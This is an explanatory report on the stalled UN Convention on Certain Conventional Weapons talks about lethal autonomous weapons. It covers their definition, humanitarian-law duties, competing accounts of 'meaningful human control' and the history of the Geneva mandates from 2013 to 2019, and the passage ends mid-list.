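# The stalled UN talks on human control over autonomous weapons

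## What are autonomous weapons, and who at the UN deals with them?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss whether such weapons need their own rules. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, and usually call the weapons under discussion "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). The law of war already applies to these weapons, but states disagree over whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, and whether any such rules should be legally binding.

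### Definition

States have no commonly agreed definition of LAWS, according to *What are LAWS?*, an introductory page from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Most definitions in circulation describe what a weapon does rather than what it looks like. *Target Selection by AWS*, by the legal scholar Sari (2026), quotes one that covers weapons which select and engage targets without human intervention, and another that adds a third function, identification. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the CCW's expert group worked on from 2024 to 2026, also includes all three functions. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

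Roughly, a system identifies a target when it matches sensor data against a stored description, selects when it chooses a particular object to attack, and engages when it applies force. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records that states argued in 2025 over whether "identify" belongs in the list. Under the draft, a system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users employ it only to damage objects or to injure, so the word "lethal" does not limit the definition to systems used to kill. A weapon also does not need artificial intelligence to qualify as autonomous. UNODA's examples begin with landmines, which operate on a simple trigger once armed.

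The expert group adopted a revised description in September 2026. Shortly before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He added that it also matters who picks the target. When the people planning an attack choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular enemy formation, the choice is theirs. A system falls within the description if the planners name only a category of targets and the system works out which objects in that category to strike.

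Loitering munitions, which are exploding drones that circle over an area until a target appears, show the difference. In some models an operator on the ground finds the target, while in others the munition's own sensors do. A munition that searches for tanks and dives on the first one it finds is clearly an autonomous weapon.

A drone is not an autonomous weapon just because it is piloted remotely. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sits at a ground station, watches video from the aircraft and decides whether to fire and at what. Software that only makes recommendations is not an autonomous weapon either, even if it does most of the identifying or does it badly, because it does not engage targets. UNODA gives the example of a computer-vision system that draws an operator's attention to notable objects in the field of view but cannot act on them.

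Automated air-defence guns are harder to classify. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount on warships, has an automatic mode in which it can detect an incoming missile, track it and open fire without an operator's command. It therefore performs all three functions, and on the chair's reading its defensive purpose does not exclude it from the description. UNODA likewise counts missile defences and sentry systems among weapons with autonomous functions. A Phalanx differs from a hunting munition in the circumstances of its use. It stays on its ship, fires for seconds at a narrow class of fast-moving objects, and has a crew beside it who can switch it off. The draft of December 2025 left room for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which is one way to handle weapons that fit the definition but worry few people.

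It is uncertain how much armies already use such weapons because, as the Turkish news channel Anews points out, public information often does not show what part a human played in a given attack.

### The duties of the user

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. The debate about autonomous weapons focuses on three of its duties: distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. The rolling text lists these as conditions for any use of LAWS. They fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. A machine has no legal duties, so the question is whether the person who uses the weapon can fulfil them.

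Suppose an officer releases a loitering munition over twenty square kilometres of contested ground for three hours, with instructions to attack armoured vehicles.

Distinction requires the officer to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. But the officer has approved a description without seeing any vehicle. That description may also fit an armoured vehicle whose crew is trying to surrender, or one that medics have taken over to carry the wounded, and the law protects both.

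Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage change with place and time. An attack on a tank might be proportionate on an empty road but disproportionate beside a bread queue. The officer does not know which of these situations the munition will find, and so has to make a single judgement in advance that covers every place it could reach in three hours.

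Under the duty of precautions, attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. This requires someone to keep paying attention and be able to stop the attack, which is difficult if nobody knows that a strike is about to happen.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this body of law, argues in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where". It adds that artificial intelligence makes this problem worse, especially AI whose outputs can vary for the same input.

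This is an advocacy paper, and "likely" is too strong for some of the weapons that fit the definition. A captain who switches on a Phalanx in open sea, for example, knows fairly well what it will shoot at. Other weapons involve uncertainty too. Artillery crews fire at places they cannot see, and the law requires them to make a reasonable judgement on the information available, not to be certain. The argument does show that the user's uncertainty grows with the area, the duration and the breadth of the target description, and that the user can reduce it by limiting those things. Under the rolling text, states should set such limits by restricting the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a system can undertake on its own. They should also ensure that a system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for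 instance by learning during the operation, because the officer's judgement concerned the old parameters. The draft prohibits the use of a system where the effects of an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC similarly does not seek a ban on all autonomous weapons. It wants to prohibit unpredictable systems and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

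### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW is a framework treaty. The convention itself holds general provisions, such as how a state joins and how the parties can add new rules, while the bans and restrictions stand in annexed protocols. UNODA lists five:

- Protocol I prohibits weapons that injure by means of fragments X-rays cannot detect.
- Protocol II, in its amended version of 1996, restricts landmines, booby traps and similar devices.
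- Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons.
- Protocol IV, of 1995, prohibits laser weapons whose makers designed them to blind people permanently.
- Protocol V, of 2003, deals with unexploded and abandoned munitions.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party may propose a further protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons within the CCW want a sixth protocol. Their favourite precedent is the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before anyone had used such a weapon in war.

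UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties to the convention, officially "High Contracting Parties", as of March 2025. Of these, 121 had accepted Protocol I, 111 the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 Protocol V. A protocol on autonomous weapons would likewise bind only the states that chose to join it.

Adopting such a protocol is difficult because the CCW decides by consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. States can stay silent rather than support it, but any single country can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains, so the agreements that pass tend to be limited to what the most reluctant state will accept. Even a state that does not intend to join a protocol, and so would never be bound by it, can prevent the others from adopting it within the CCW.

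Three bodies handle the subject. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work. The parties to the convention created it at a Review Conference in 2016, and it first met in 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes it as open to all parties, states outside the convention, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. It had ten days of formal meetings each year from 2024 to 2026. The group can draft and recommend, but it cannot adopt a treaty. Its mandate, in the report of the GGE on LAWS (2022), requires it to adopt its reports by consensus.

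The annual Meeting of the High Contracting Parties sets the group's instructions and dates. The 2023 meeting told the group to formulate elements of an instrument, a decision that the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) recalled in its report. Some of these meetings deal only with administrative matters. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, and set the group's sessions for the following year.

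The Review Conference, the convention's main decision-making meeting, takes place about every five years. The parties examine how the treaty is working and consider proposals for additional protocols. The sixth took place in December 2021 and the seventh on 16–21 November 2026. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the experts' final report to the preparatory meeting for the seventh, along with recommendations that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the group should continue. The same governments sit in all three bodies, so a state that dislikes a proposal can object to it among the experts and then again at the meeting that decides.

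### The General Assembly

The other UN forum is the General Assembly in New York. All 193 UN members have one vote each, including more than sixty that have not joined the CCW. Draft resolutions on disarmament go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which also includes every member, and then to the full Assembly. Under the UN Charter, a resolution needs a majority of the members present and voting, or two thirds on questions the Charter treats as important. No state has a veto, whereas a single objection can block a text in the CCW talks in Geneva. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution in which 163 states, by the ICRC's count, called for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons.

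But the Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and they don't legally bind any government, even one that votes for them. Through a resolution, the Assembly can show how many states hold a position, request a report from the Secretary-General or arrange consultations. It can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, values the Assembly for its breadth, and in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) it urged states to welcome the chance to take up the whole range of issues "comprehensively and inclusively in New York".

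### The possible outcomes

Diplomats use "instrument" for any agreed text, whatever its legal standing. The possible outcomes of the Geneva talks can be seen as a series of steps, and much of the later disagreement is about which step comes next.

The weakest type of mandate is one to hold discussions. The 2013 mandate, under which the first meetings took place, was only "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised. Such discussions produce a report that commits nobody to anything.

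Elements are agreed paragraphs that could go into an instrument later. The 2023 mandate asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to other diplomats, calls this a carefully crafted formula. The last four words let states that wanted a treaty and states that did not work on the same paragraphs, because nobody had to concede what the paragraphs were for. Elements have no legal force of their own, which Turkey put on record in September 2026 before it accepted them.

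A political declaration goes further. Governments publicly commit to principles, such as that people must keep control over the use of force, and a government that breaks its commitment faces political consequences but no legal ones. A binding protocol is the strongest option. It requires a mandate to negotiate and a text that no party blocks, and it becomes law only for the states that then accept it.

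The ladder is a simplification. States may skip the declaration, and some do not want to take any of the steps. Digital Watch's summaries of the group's reports include, from 2018 onwards, the view that no further legal measures are needed. Still, the ladder explains why delegations argue over single verbs. At the Review Conference of November 2026, some would not accept "negotiate" in the new mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", as its president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. English-language accounts also give the word as "elaborate". Either verb allows the experts to draft an instrument without a prior commitment to make it a treaty.

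Since 21 November 2026, the talks have had a mandate that goes further than drafting elements of an instrument but stops short of treaty negotiations. The CCW still has no protocol on autonomous weapons. In 2027 and 2028, the expert group is to elaborate an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons, along with other possible measures. It is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

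## What does "meaningful human control" mean?

By 2018, states broadly agreed on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons, according to an ICRC summary cited in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They agree far less on what that control consists of. The best-known term for it is "meaningful human control", and at least four accounts of this or a similar idea are in use.

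### Origin of the phrase

The phrase goes back to *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for laws to prevent harm from weapons. The paper responded to two official British statements that were hard to reconcile. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data. According to the note, this would be entirely legal if the system properly made the assessments the law requires.

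The term "human control" may exclude very little on its own. Article 36 pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even with a fully autonomous weapon. The group added "meaningful" so that setting parameters would not by itself count as control. It also wanted to exclude empty approvals, and later told members of parliament in a briefing that control has to be more than a person "pressing a button when instructed by a computer" (Article 36, 2015).

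The 2013 paper names three requirements, without claiming that the list is complete:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a specific object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects will be.
- **Action.** A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

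This applies to "individual attacks". One attack may include several target objects, but control stops being meaningful when a system carries out a series of attacks that each require a new judgment about the target and its surroundings. The paper did not require human approval of every shot. It discussed anti-missile guns on ships, where the case for lawful use depends on the operator understanding the sensors and controlling where and for how long the guns run.

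Many later users of the phrase dropped the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were using the phrase for control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, or over single attacks. A commander can have much control in one sense and little in another. Campaigners built the phrase into their definition of what they wanted to ban. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) describes fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without meaningful human control. Under that definition, nobody can say which weapons a ban would cover until they have settled what control is.

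### An example, and the "loop"

Suppose an army has picked up signs of truck-mounted enemy air-defence radars in a square of farmland ten kilometres on each side. An officer launches a loitering munition that carries a description of such vehicles. It searches the square for up to 40 minutes, compares what its sensors detect with the description, and dives on the first match. Over a radio link, the officer can see its camera picture and call it back. If it finds nothing, it comes down in an empty field.

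Similar weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when the Israeli Harpy could detect and destroy radar emitters. The Harpy is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

Military writers often describe an officer's role by her place in a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to attack and firing. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon sends her a picture of the target and waits for her approval. With a human *on the loop*, it attacks unless she stops it. With a human *out of the loop*, she cannot intervene after launch.

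The Pentagon has its own categories, which correspond only roughly to these. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but the operator can override it. Just Security matches the first to "in the loop" and the second to "on the loop". But the Pentagon also counts fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous, according to the definition reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), even though the human decision comes before launch and nobody has to approve the missile again afterwards.

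It is also unclear how specific a target group has to be. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a specific tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, are they still attacking the group that a person selected? The radar mission has a similar problem. If the officer has located one battery of three trucks, the munition looks semi-autonomous. If she knows only that there are radars somewhere in the square, it is autonomous, although the hardware and the flight are the same.

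Commanders can also move the human in or out of the loop without changing the weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, with an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still had to decide on each attack. Terms such as "on the loop" therefore specify when a person may act, but not whether she is in a position to act well.

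### Why pressing the button may not be enough

The version that looks safest keeps the officer in the loop. The munition flies at 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres a second, and recognises a truck from one kilometre away. If it keeps flying towards the truck, the officer has 20 seconds to judge from a small picture whether the truck really is a military radar, look for people nearby and weigh the possible harm. She could order another circle, but the truck may drive off, and she may have other munitions to watch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote earlier writers' description of the worst case, a person "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on". Such a person causes the strike but lacks the information or the options to decide otherwise.

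More time does not necessarily solve the problem, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some worked with the instruments alone, and others also had a computer aid that announced important events and recommended responses. The instruments were always accurate, but the aid sometimes failed, though it was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the events it missed, while students without it noticed about 97 per cent of those events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, the students who had it followed the recommendation roughly two thirds of the time.

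These percentages come from students in a simulator, so they do not carry over to soldiers in a targeting cell. But the same research group found comparable errors among professional pilots, so inexperience alone does not explain the effect. An aid that is nearly always right gives its user little practice in catching its errors. If the first thirty trucks that the munition flags are all radars, the officer may hardly look at the thirty-first.

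She may also not know what the software responds to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had deliberately built it that way for *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 suspected the snow. After the students saw which parts of each picture had produced the prediction, only three still trusted it and 25 suspected the snow.

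The munition's software might likewise respond to the shape of a truck's antenna, in which case a television van would also match. An officer who sees only the label "radar vehicle" cannot guess this. The wolf experiment is small, but it suggests that a better display can give the operator some of the information she lacks, so control depends on the system's design as well as her diligence.

### The Red Cross account: limits on the mission

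The ICRC focuses mainly on controlling the task a commander gives the weapon. It would restrict the types of targets and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. Its formal 2021 position adds that people must be able to supervise the weapon effectively, intervene in time and deactivate it.

The radar mission does fairly well on this list. Military radar trucks are military objects by nature, unlike ordinary lorries, which an army may or may not be using. Searching one square for 40 minutes limits how much the situation can change, and one munition can make only one strike. The officer can watch the munition and recall it. Whether the "situation" is acceptable depends on what is happening on the farmland. If harvesters are at work beside the road, the ICRC would have reason to object, even though nothing about the weapon has changed.

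This account is practical because a military lawyer can check most of it in the mission plan before launch, and diplomats can turn it into treaty paragraphs. But it does not set numerical limits, such as whether ten kilometres is acceptable and fifteen too much. Restricting the area also does not correct a bad classifier, since a munition that confuses television vans with radars will still do so within a small area. The ICRC therefore asks for a separate prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

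### The philosophical account: tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Under that theory, a person is responsible if the process behind the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with a severe phobia may see a good reason to leave the house and still be unable to do so, and a brainwashed person acts on reasons somebody else planted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions to actions that people carry out through machines.

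Their *tracking* condition requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The test is counterfactual, and they take its form from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. It is not enough that the munition hits a radar today. For the radar mission, the condition comes to something like this:

1. If the truck were not a military radar, the system would not treat it as one.
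2. If it were a military radar, the system would recognise it under varied conditions.
3. If a good reason against the attack arose, such as children next to the truck, the attack would not go ahead.

The wolf classifier fails this kind of test, since it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. "System" here includes the people, interfaces and procedures as well as the munition, so the officer with her recall link can supply part of the responsiveness that the software lacks. Planners can also choose surroundings where hard cases are rare, much as engineers could give self-driving cars a lane without pedestrians. The condition is therefore a reason for the ICRC's limits on area and situation.

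*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what its effects may be, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. That understanding may come well before the attack, just as we blame a drunk driver for deciding to drink rather than for his impaired reflexes. For the radar mission, it is enough in principle if the officer knew at launch how the munition classifies vehicles, how often it errs, and that she would answer for a mistake.

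The condition is hard to meet because knowledge and responsibility can end up with different people. The programmers may know the munition's weaknesses but assume that commanders will deal with them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the munition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that nobody satisfies the condition in such a case, however competent and well-meaning everyone is. They therefore reject the view that correct NATO targeting procedures are enough by themselves. They also disagree with writers who insist on a human decision close in time to every attack, because they think control can work at a distance if the system and the people are fit for it.

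Meaningful human control in this sense makes people answerable for an attack, but the attack can still be unlawful. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she wants and she is plainly responsible.

This account explains better than the others why control matters, but it is difficult to write into a rule. It doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons to count as "responsive", or whose reasons count, and its authors accept that people will disagree about both. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tried to remove an ambiguity in the framework and make it easier for designers to apply, so the framework was still being developed four years later.

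### The American formula: appropriate human judgment

The United States does not use "meaningful human control" in its own rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The first version dates from November 2012, some months before Article 36's paper.

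The directive deliberately does not specify which levels are appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation. The directive's other requirements are more definite. Testing must give enough confidence that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, break off or ask the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

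Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before the armed forces field them. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles do not need these approvals if they select only "materiel" targets, meaning objects, not people. The radar munition attacks without an operator's command and does not defend a base, so it would need the approvals unless the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

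Compared with the accounts above, the Pentagon's directive is chiefly a standard for how an institution designs and approves weapons. It relies on commanders to choose suitable limits for each mission and requires that the weapon stay within them. Critics can fairly object that the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide for itself whether it has met the standard. But the directive does have substance, because its rule on breaking off an engagement is more concrete than anything in Article 36's three requirements.

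On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of Washington Post reporting. The 2023 text was still in force then, with a rewrite under way.

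Congress may define the formula more precisely. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee that would require operators to be able to supervise weapons and to intervene or stop them. The weapons would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and the military would have to keep records of how the weapons selected targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and it was unclear in the summer whether the Senate language would survive.

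### Changing one parameter at a time

The table shows how the conditions stated in these sources apply to the radar mission and to three versions of it that each change one parameter. None of the sources evaluates the mission itself.

| Mission | Article 36 | ICRC | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Department of Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicles, 10 km square, 40 minutes, recall link | Probably controlled, but the officer may not learn why the munition picked this truck | Controlled, if few civilians are nearby | Controlled, if the system passes the counterfactual tests and the officer understands it | Allowed after senior review |
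| Target class "persons" | Not controlled | Prohibited | Not controlled, unless the system can respond to what people are doing | Allowed after senior review |
| 100 km square | Not controlled | Beyond reasonable limits | Probably not controlled | Allowed, if it fits the commander's intentions and the tests |
| No recall link | Possibly controlled | Not controlled | Depends on the munition's own responsiveness | Allowed, if the munition can break off by itself |

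Views differ most sharply on weapons that target people rather than radar vehicles. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons that target people directly, no matter where or how briefly they operate. Article 36 has also come to see such a prohibition as critical. The Delft philosophers' answer depends on what the system can do. In 2018 they judged that existing robots could not distinguish civilians who appear to be taking part in armed resistance from other civilians. Recognition software has improved greatly since then, but better recognition solves only part of the problem. A soldier who is surrendering may look almost the same as one who is not, and the law protects only the one who is surrendering. The American directive does not ban weapons that target people, but it excludes them from the shortcut for defensive systems, and the law of war still applies to their use.

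Widening the square to 100 kilometres on each side multiplies the area by a hundred, to 10,000 square kilometres, about the size of Lebanon. In 40 minutes the munition flies only 120 kilometres, so it can cross this area little more than once. The officer no longer knows which part it will search or which villages lie near the truck it finds. This fails Article 36's demand for information about the target area and defeats the purpose of the ICRC's geographical limit. The tracking condition could still be met in theory, if the munition reacted correctly everywhere, but tracing would probably fail in practice because nobody could foresee the likely effects in such varied surroundings. The larger area could still satisfy the directive's test of matching the commander's intentions, because a commander can intend a very large area.

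If the recall link is removed, the officer still launches the weapon by a positive act, and Article 36's three requirements do not mention recall. The ICRC's position, however, requires the ability to intervene and deactivate. An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, but it lands within a minute or so, while the munition searches for 40 minutes, during which a family may stop beside the truck. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, losing the link matters to the extent that the munition depended on the officer to notice such things. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot get operator input has to end the engagement itself when it would otherwise leave its limits. The Senate draft would bring American law closer to the ICRC on this point by requiring methods to intervene or terminate.

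### Is the phrase too vague for law?

These differences give sceptics a strong argument. If experts can disagree about whether the same mission is under meaningful human control, a soldier cannot know what the rule requires and a court cannot easily enforce it. Any government could also declare that its weapons comply. Supporters admit the difficulty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their paper because policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory from which to derive regulations or designs. The American formula is no clearer, and Just Security describes both as ambiguous.

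The usual reply is that the law of war already works with vague terms. The duties of proportionality and precaution depend on the words "excessive" and "feasible", and no treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are excessive for the destruction of one radar. Article 36 noted in 2013 that nobody can state the point at which harm becomes excessive, because finding it takes a moral judgement, and that legal scholars and states interpret the rule differently. On this view, the vagueness is a reason to keep people in control. If the law depends on judgement, and develops as people argue about one another's judgements, then handing those judgements to machines would change the law.

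The reply succeeds only in part. "Excessive" doesn't specify how much harm is too much, but everyone agrees that a commander has to compare expected civilian harm with military advantage. Armies also have manuals, training and decades of argued cases to guide them. "Meaningful human control" is vague about how much control is enough and also, as UNIDIR pointed out, about what must be controlled. A treaty could fix the second problem by saying that control applies to each attack and by listing the limits a commander must set. Some uncertainty about how much control is enough would remain, as similar uncertainty does in the rest of the law of war.

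### Why the Geneva drafts chose other words

The drafts in Geneva use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines elements that different governments already used. "Judgement" and "appropriate" match the American directive, and "control" is the central word for campaigners and the states that side with them. "Context-appropriate" also appears in British policy. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, the United Kingdom called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*.

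The positions always overlapped to some extent. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes Britain's promise of meaningful human control *through* context-appropriate human involvement. It also quotes NATO's principles, which refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The consensus rule probably explains the compromise. The United States would have had to give up its own formula to accept a text that required "meaningful human control", and a text that mentioned only "judgment" would have disappointed the states that wanted control. A UNIDIR publication quoted by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had called "judgment" the more passive term. Because the text included both nouns, neither side had to concede. The adjective also reflects the view, shared by most accounts, that the right kind of supervision depends on the circumstances. Supervision that suits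 a ship's gun in open sea, for example, would not suit a munition over a town.

Delegations agreed on the wording but were still debating what the term meant in September 2025, Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It*. Russia holds that each state should choose its own form of control. The group Article 36 nevertheless accepted the compromise. Its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* describes the draft's requirements of "appropriate human judgement and control" as vital to protecting the role of human decision-makers in the law of war. The group's main regret was that the draft did not prohibit weapons that target people.

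## What did the Geneva talks produce between 2014 and 2023?

By the end of 2023 the CCW talks had produced eleven agreed principles, a group of experts that states renewed every year or two, and an instruction to that group to draft elements of an instrument. They had not produced a binding rule or a decision to negotiate one. Much of the progress and disagreement concerned the wording of the mandates, which defined what diplomats were allowed to do.

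### The mandate of 2013

The subject first came up at the UN in spring 2013, when Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, raised it in the Human Rights Council. Six months later the parties to the CCW took it over. On 11 November the French ambassador chairing that year's meeting proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts, as Gandenberger (2013) recounts in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*. The parties adopted the proposal on 15 November and added a fourth day. More than thirty delegations had spoken in favour, including the United States, China, Israel and the United Kingdom.

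States argued over the draft's wording, which referred to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Cuba wanted to delete the reference to emerging technologies, but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies, which also failed. Keeping only "emerging" probably suited states that already owned automated air defences or loitering munitions, since the word suggests weapons that nobody has yet. India succeeded in adding that the talks should take place in the context of the convention's "objectives and purposes".

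According to the Carnegie Council, the consensus rule was clearly important to the states that chose the CCW as the forum. Austria and Brazil put on record that talks in the CCW should not stop other UN bodies from acting.

### Three informal meetings, 2014–2016

The experts met from 13 to 16 May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014) describes this as the first multilateral meeting ever held on the topic. Under the mandate reproduced on UNODA's page on the *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the chair was to report on the discussions "under his own responsibility", so governments did not have to agree to his report.

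A second meeting followed in 2015, and that November the parties decided to hold a third, as Reaching Critical Will reported in *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015). According to UNODA, the parties allowed the experts at the third meeting, in April 2016, to "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work". It was the first of these meetings at which states could produce a text together, though they could still only make recommendations.

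The discussion moved slowly. Two participants wrote in Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016) that the four main issues from the first meeting, among them definitions, human control and accountability, were just as relevant two years later. Governments were also far apart, according to Acheson's *UN agrees to more talks on autonomous weapons* (2016). Fourteen states wanted a treaty to prevent the development and use of these weapons. Israel, Japan, Russia and the United Kingdom argued that such weapons were in the distant future and might never exist. The United States spoke favourably of more autonomy, which it expected to make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties.

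Acheson, who campaigns for a ban, suspects that some states chose futuristic definitions so that no rule would apply to any weapon they might build. She cannot prove the motive, but such a definition would have that effect. It would exclude the radar-hunting Harpy, which already existed.

The meeting ended with a recommendation to set up a formal group of governmental experts. According to the Arms Control Association, the group would "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Acheson called this unambitious, and the wording is cautious, because the experts would only look for possible recommendations rather than choose an option.

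### Russia and the creation of the expert group

In September 2016, as the parties prepared for the Fifth Review Conference, about thirty delegations endorsed the recommendation, but the United States did not. *From killer robots to incendiary weapons* (Roele, 2016) reports that the United States wanted the talks to continue but thought it premature to make them formal, and that Russia was similarly cautious.

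Wareham (2017), then the campaign's coordinator, writes in *Report on Activities* that by December Russia was the only country to address the subject at the conference without explicitly supporting the group. Russia held out until the conference president moved to gavel the decision through. Its delegate then said that a formal group was still "premature", but that Russia would abstain because it was not its tradition to block arms control discussions "which do not in a direct fashion undermine the military defense capacity" of the country.

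The statement also contained a warning, because a treaty that limited Russian weapons would fall outside the tradition that the delegate described.

The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) gave the new group ten days of meetings in 2017, in two sessions, under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. It scheduled the first session for April if the convention's finances allowed, and otherwise for August. The group met in neither month and held only one session that year, from 13 to 17 November.

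That session did produce an agreed report. The states concluded that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. They also agreed that their work should not hamper civilian research.

According to Digital Watch, the group sorted the proposals for what to do next into four options in 2018. States could conclude a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, make a political declaration on principles such as human control, keep studying how people and machines interact and how existing law applies, or do nothing further on the grounds that existing law was enough. The group did not choose among them in 2018 or in 2019, when the parties also cut its meeting time from ten days to seven.

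### The eleven guiding principles

The experts did manage to agree on principles. They drew up ten in 2018 and added an eleventh, on the interaction of people and machines, in 2019. That November the annual meeting of the parties endorsed all eleven, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2019) lists under the letters (a) to (k). They fall into four groups:

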